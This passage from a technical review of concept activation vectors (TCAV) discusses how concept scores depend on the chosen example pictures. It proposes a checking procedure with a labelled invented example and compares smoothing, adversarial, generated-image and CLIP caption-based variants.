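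A concept that is easy to learn may also play no part in the network's decisions. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a classifier on ISIC 2019 without any microscope artefact, then tested it on skin photographs with one inserted. They inserted it mainly on melanomas and varied its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network had never seen the artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on it. Yet the importance that a linear classifier assigned to the artefact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts and classes. Importance scores based on CAVs stayed high and drifted irregularly.

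The formula for side attributes predicts this result. If nearly every picture with the artefact is a melanoma, the "microscope" direction contains much of the "melanoma" direction, which the network certainly uses. The shares that Rane and colleagues report are not TCAV scores. A network can also react to a black ring that was absent from its training pictures, so its sensitivity need not be exactly zero. But the network stayed the same throughout, so the rise can only have come from the test pictures.

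In Rane and colleagues' experiments with brain scans, a person's sex was easy to predict from two networks, but they found that only one relied on it. The first network predicted age. After age itself, employment status and sex were the easiest concepts to predict from its output. Employment status, at least, was presumably easy to predict because it changes with age. When Rane and colleagues held age and the other leading concepts fixed, they found no significant dependence on either employment status or sex. The second network detected binge drinking with 60% accuracy. Sex was again easy to predict from its activations, but this network did rely on it. When they retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%.

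## Ways to detect and reduce dependence on the examples

The usual significance test for TCAV redraws only the negative examples, so it can't reveal that a score depends on the concept set. An analyst can test for this by building the concept set more than once from different pictures and comparing the scores. Researchers have also proposed several changes to TCAV, but most address only sampling noise.

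### A checking procedure

These steps are for images, but they also work for text. The formulas in step 4 apply to difference-of-means CAVs.

1. Write down the concept's definition before collecting any pictures. For "striped", this means deciding whether a single band counts, whether the stripes must cover the whole object, and which attributes are likely to accompany stripes, such as fur or cloth. An analyst who writes this down first can't quietly redefine the concept after seeing the score.
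2. Collect concept sets from at least two sources that differ in these accompanying attributes, with negatives from each source. Hold back a quarter of the pictures. Keep related pictures, such as several photographs of one animal, on the same side of this split.
3. Measure each CAV's AUC on held-out pictures from its own source and from the other source. A high AUC on the first and a much lower one on the second suggest that the CAV relies on attributes that the sources don't share.
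4. Split each source in half, build a CAV from each half and compute their cosine similarity h. Then apply the earlier corrections for set size, r = 2h/(1 + h), and for sampling noise, which divides the similarity between the two sources' CAVs by √(r₁r₂).
5. Resample the concept pictures and the negatives together. Draw as many of each as before, with replacement, then compute a new CAV and TCAV score, and repeat this a few hundred times.
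6. For each source, report the average score and the range that contains the middle 90% of the scores. Also report how often a class picture's concept sensitivity has the same sign with both sources. If the two scores are p and q, unrelated signs would agree in a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the pictures, so only agreement above that level is informative.

The analyst should repeat the procedure in several layers. Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs from two layers consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations changes the later layer's activations by exactly the second. They found that CAVs for the same concept generally fail this test, so a CAV in another layer may represent something different even if it is trained on the same pictures.

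### A made-up case

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes raise a network's score for "zebra". They collect 160 striped pictures from a texture collection and 160 from a search engine, with as many negatives from each, and hold back 40 of every 160. They decide in advance to report a positive effect only if the middle 90% of scores lies above 0.5 for every source. These are the results, with invented numbers:

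| Check | Texture collection | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on its own held-out pictures | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| AUC on the other source's pictures | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Similarity of CAVs from split halves | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average TCAV score | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Middle 90% of scores | 0.86–0.98 | 0.35–0.88 |

The CAVs from the two sources have a cosine similarity of 0.40. Split halves give r = 0.82 and r = 0.67 for the two sources, so the similarity would be about 0.54 without noise. More pictures from the same sources would therefore not make the directions agree. The directional derivatives for the two CAVs have the same sign on 66% of the zebra pictures, barely more than the 62% expected if the signs were unrelated.

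The search-engine set fails the rule, so the analyst looks through it. About 70 of its 120 training pictures show people in striped shirts, but hardly any of its negatives show people. The analyst replaces 70 negatives with pictures of people in plain shirts, so that people and shirts are about equally common in both sets and mostly cancel out in the CAV. The AUC on the texture pictures rises to 0.87, and the average score rises to 0.88, with a range of 0.77–0.95. The signs now agree for 90% of the zebra pictures, compared with the 83% expected if the signs were unrelated.

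The new result satisfies the rule, but the analyst changed the set after seeing a score that didn't fit. Someone who keeps adjusting pictures until the scores agree will eventually get agreement, regardless of how the network behaves. The analyst therefore collects a third set from a photo archive, balances its negatives in the same way and computes the score once, getting 0.90 with a range of 0.81–0.96.

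They report that stripes raise the zebra score for most zebra pictures in this layer, and they publish all four scores, including the 0.64. If the third score had been near 0.5, they would have had to report that the answer depends on the source.

### A smooth score instead of a count of signs

The score that Schnoor and colleagues propose in *α-TCAV* addresses sampling noise. In its general form, the score for a class with m pictures is

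score = (1/m) Σ_i Φ(κ S_i / τ_i)

where S_i is the concept sensitivity of picture i and τ_i is its standard deviation from sampling noise, as before. The new number, κ, sets how sharply the score reacts to the sign. A very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and a κ near zero gives 0.5 for every class. The version described earlier has κ = 1, and Schnoor and colleagues call this choice calibrated because each term is then the probability of a positive true sensitivity.

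For a difference-of-means CAV, τ needs no large covariance matrix. The analyst takes the dot product of the picture's gradient with the activations of every concept picture and every negative. S is the difference between the two groups' averages, and τ is the standard error of that difference:

τ² = s_C²/M + s_N²/N

Here s_C and s_N are the standard deviations of the dot products in the two groups. Suppose the dot products average 0.5 for 30 concept pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and 0.1 for 300 negatives, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then S = 0.4 and τ = 0.24, so S/τ is 1.7 and the picture counts as 0.96 instead of 1.

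The smooth score with κ = 1 also approximates the average TCAV score over many resamples of the examples, so it can replace part of step 5. Resampling spreads the sensitivity around S with a standard deviation of about τ, so the sensitivity is positive in a fraction of about Φ(S/τ) of the resamples. Finding the range of the scores still requires resampling.

In their experiment with the CUB bird photographs, described earlier, Schnoor and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with three different random starts and compared four scores:

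- the ordinary TCAV score
- the average of five runs, each with a fifth of the examples
- the smooth score with κ = 1
- the smooth score with κ = 0.5, which they chose to match the average of five runs

The ordinary score varied most from draw to draw, and the smooth score with κ = 0.5 varied least. The measure of accuracy was the squared difference between each picture's score and its sign under each of the two reference directions.

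The best κ depended on the reference. For the simple contrast between pictures with and without the attribute, κ = 1 did best overall. For the species-balanced reference, κ = 0.5 was generally the safer choice. A calibrated score reflects confidence in the direction that the examples define, which is harmful if that direction is wrong. Schnoor and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing cannot remove confounding with species. Smoothing also left the ranking of concepts almost unchanged, so it helps little if an analyst only wants to rank well-separated concepts.

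### One CAV or many

Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to divide the negatives among several runs conflicts with Schnoor and colleagues' advice to use every example for one CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs and found that the variance of the average score fell as the number of runs grew. This is good evidence that more runs give a more repeatable score, but it doesn't show that the score is closer to what unlimited examples would give.

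Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under the normal model and with τ known exactly, the smooth score with κ = 1/√(s − 1) has the same expected value as the average of s runs and never a larger variance. This is because many different batches could have produced the same overall CAV, and the smooth score equals the average result over all of them. For a picture whose true sensitivity is zero, the smooth score's variance is about a third lower than that of the average of s runs.

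The normal model also shows when splitting the examples across runs helps. The table gives the average squared error relative to the true sign, which is 1 for a picture with a positive sensitivity. The first column gives the true sensitivity, measured in units of τ for a CAV that uses all the examples. Each of the ten runs uses a tenth of the concept pictures and a tenth of the negatives.

| True sensitivity | One CAV, sign only | Ten CAVs, average of signs | One CAV, smooth score with κ = 1 |
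|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Dividing the examples reduces the error for weak effects, where a single sign is nearly random. For clear effects, it makes the error about four times as large, because each run has a noisier CAV. The smooth score does about as well as the better of dividing and not dividing, or beats both, so an analyst who can compute τ has little reason to divide the examples.

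The table makes Wenkmann and Garreau's advice look more harmful than it is, because they divide only the negatives and use the whole concept set in every run. If the concept set causes most of the noise, dividing the negatives does little harm.

### Adversarial TCAV

An earlier attempt to stabilise TCAV came from Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*. They changed every concept picture and every random input slightly before computing its activations:

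x_new = x + ε · sign(∇h_k(x))

Here h_k is the network's output for k, the class it predicts for x, and ε is a small step size. The change makes the network more confident in its prediction. The network usually predicts different classes for concept pictures and random inputs, so the change moves the two groups apart and makes them easier to separate. Soni and colleagues also trained ten classifiers on different random examples and averaged their weights.

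They measured how well a CAV finds pictures that contain its concept, not how stable the TCAV scores are. With 50 random seeds and the network VGG16, these were the shares of relevant pictures that the CAVs found:

| Concept | Standard CAV: mean | Standard CAV: standard deviation | Adversarial CAV: mean | Adversarial CAV: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 18.4% | 11.1 | 76.8% | 3.4 |
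| Cat's tail | 51.9% | 20.9 | 80.6% | 6.4 |
| Cat's fur | 42.9% | 10.6 | 56.4% | 4.0 |

Most of the gain in stability may come from averaging. Averaging ten independent results divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. Dividing the three standard deviations for the standard CAV by that gives 3.5, 6.6 and 3.3, close to what Soni and colleagues found. They also tried random activations perpendicular to the concept activations. This helped slightly for fins, but for tails it gave a lower average and a standard deviation of 12.9.

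The perturbation could also bias a TCAV score. If the network classifies most of the "tail" pictures as cats, the perturbation pushes their activations towards "cat", and the CAV for "tail" then partly represents "cat". This would raise the concept sensitivity for the cat classes whether or not the network uses tails to recognise cats. Adversarial TCAV therefore reduces the noise from random inputs but may make the concept set less representative. Resampling and smooth scores also reduce this noise, without changing the pictures.

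### Generated pictures

Generating concept pictures makes it easy to build a large set, which reduces sampling noise. But the earlier comparison by Astolfi and colleagues showed that this doesn't make the set representative. They also describe an earlier attempt to refine the generator with a few real pictures, which still gave worse results for complex concepts such as three-dimensional objects.

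Someone also has to check the pictures. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) presents a variant of TCAV that measures how much a concept contributes to a prediction and where it appears in the picture. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 200 pictures each for concepts such as "pews", "fresco" and "brass", with only the concept's name as the prompt. They still had to remove errors and artefacts by hand.

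Generators are also useful for checking a score. Astolfi and colleagues used an image editor to remove a concept from pictures of the class, such as the grass from a picture of a golf ball, and then ran the classifier again. Larger drops in class probability tended to come with larger drops in the concept's importance (rank correlation 0.66). This check is valuable because the drop in probability doesn't depend on any CAV.

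The importance scores in this test came from Visual-TCAV. Removing the concept lowered them by 0.031 on average with CAVs from real pictures, but only by 0.013–0.016 with CAVs from generated pictures. This suggests that the CAVs from generated pictures represent more than the concept, such as a style that the editor left in place. The editor may also remove too much. Astolfi and colleagues asked it to remove "sphere" from golf balls, but without its round shape the object is barely a golf ball, so a fall in the class probability does not isolate the effect of roundness.

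### Captions instead of pictures

Other methods take the concept from a caption, using a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, where cosine similarity measures how well an image matches a text. The network under study has its own activation space, so these methods need a way to transfer the concept into that space.

According to Astolfi and colleagues, Text2Concept (2023) does this by training a linear layer to translate CLIP's vectors into the network's activations. Applying that layer to CLIP's vector for "striped" gives a CAV.

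Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, use CLIP's scores instead. They take a pool of 1,000 pictures, half of which match the caption very well and half very badly according to CLIP. They then look for the direction v that minimises

(1/1000) Σ_x [cos(v, f(x)) − c(x)]²

where f(x) is the network's activation vector and c(x) is CLIP's score for picture x and the caption. The CAV learns to rank the pictures as CLIP does. CLIP's scores have a different average and spread from similarities in the network, so Huang and colleagues rescale them first. They also average over several wordings of the caption and give more weight to pictures whose similarity to known concept pictures varies little.

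They tested the method on 468 Broden concepts and nine networks. The accuracies are averages over the concepts:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CAV | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Text2Concept | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial TCAV with perpendicular negatives | 72.6% | 73.2% |
| CLIP's scores without rescaling | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| CLIP's scores with all three additions | 77.5% | 76.5% |

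This experiment shows that captions help when labelled pictures are very scarce. It doesn't show how well captions work alone, because every CAV was also trained on 10 labelled concept pictures and 10 negatives. The advantage over standard CAVs would probably shrink with 100 labelled pictures.

Huang and colleagues also measured how well each CAV aligns with the gradient of a class that has a similar name. This alignment rose from 7.2 to 26.1 for ResNet-50, which they count as better quality. A higher value can mean a purer concept, but it can also mean that the CAV represents more side attributes that the class shares. For example, a "skyscraper" CAV that also represents streets and sky would align better with a city class.

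### Attaching uncertainty to caption concepts

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, start from the problem that a concept may be rare in the probe dataset or missing from the network's activations. Their method, U-ACE, first measures how well any direction in the network can reproduce CLIP's scores for a caption across the probe dataset. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores gives an angle α, which is small if the match is good. If θ is the angle between a picture and the caption in CLIP's space, the estimated strength of the concept in that picture is

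cos θ cos α ± sin θ sin α

The first term is the estimate and the second is its uncertainty. For a picture with θ = 75°, a good match with α = 20° gives 0.24 ± 0.33, and a poor match with α = 70° gives 0.09 ± 0.91. U-ACE then fits a linear regression that predicts the class output from all the concept strengths and pulls the weights of uncertain concepts towards zero. In this example, the penalty on the poorly matched concept's weight would be about 7.6 times as strong as the penalty on the other's.

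The method partly addresses mismatch between datasets. Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal with the same kind of scene classifier, 50 scenes and about 730 concepts. They ranked the concepts for each scene and measured how far a concept moved between the two rankings, as a share of the list:

| Method | Average shift between ADE20k and Pascal |
|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.41 |
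| Regression on human concept labels | 0.41 |
| Two other caption-based methods | 0.32 and 0.33 |
| U-ACE | 0.19 |

TCAV's result of 0.41 is worse than chance, since two random rankings would differ by a third of the list on average, but the test was unfair to TCAV. Piratla and colleagues used the last layer before the class outputs, where the score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1, and they ordered concepts with equal scores alphabetically. The TCAV ranking may therefore have depended mostly on alphabetical order.

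The smaller shift for U-ACE is more informative, but a method that gave every concept a weight of zero would have no shift. Piratla and colleagues therefore also compared each method with the regression on human labels. For the 20 concepts that this regression ranked highest, U-ACE's ranks were off by 0.09 with ADE20k and 0.11 with Pascal. These were the smallest errors of the four methods with each dataset, so U-ACE evidently does more than shrink all the weights.

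The uncertainty estimate can be too low when a layer has more units than the probe dataset has pictures. Some direction in the layer can then reproduce almost any list of scores, so α can be close to zero even for a concept that the network doesn't encode. The method is therefore safer in a layer of 512 units with thousands of pictures than in an early layer with 200,000 units.

The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) proposes representing each concept as a distribution instead of a single vector. The distribution would show how much a concept's representation varies, but it would still depend on the chosen examples or captions.

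### Whether captions remove the dependence

With a caption, analysts don't choose concept pictures, so differences in their choices can't affect the CAV. Two analysts who type the same word and use the same CLIP model and picture pool get nearly the same CAV. But CLIP learned what "striped" means from captioned pictures, which also have side attributes.

The earlier model of attributes shows what happens to them. Suppose that CLIP's score for "striped" is a constant plus a weight b_j for each attribute j that the picture has, and that each attribute shifts the network's activations by d_j. If the attributes vary independently in the pool, a direction v that reproduces CLIP's scores must satisfy

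v · d_j = b_j for every attribute j

If CLIP was trained on many images of striped animals and gives fur a positive weight for "striped", the CAV will also treat fur as evidence of stripes. A larger pool doesn't change this, because the weight comes from CLIP.

The result also depends on the pool of pictures. If every striped picture in it is furry and no other picture is, the fit determines only the sum of the weights for stripes and fur, not each weight separately. Even in a varied pool, fitting scores by least squares gives weights that depend on how the network's units vary together in those pictures, just as a trained classifier's weights do. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of pool affected the quality of their CAVs. The wording of the captions also matters, since averaging over several captions raised the accuracy for ResNet-18 from 74.9% to 76.4%.

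Captions therefore remove the sampling noise of a small concept set, but they move the problem of unrepresentative examples to the vision-language model. An analyst can look through 120 concept pictures and notice the striped shirts, but can't check all the pictures used to train CLIP. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that U-ACE doesn't account for gaps in what the vision-language model has learned about a concept. This matters most in specialised fields, where a general model may represent a concept such as "irregular streaks" in a skin lesion only imprecisely and still give every picture a score.

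A caption is still useful as one more source in step 2 of the checking procedure. The usual resampling would be misleading because there are no concept pictures to redraw, so the caption's CAV would look perfectly stable. The analyst should instead vary the wording, the pool and, if possible, the vision-language model, and compare the resulting CAVs and scores with those from pictures that a person has checked.
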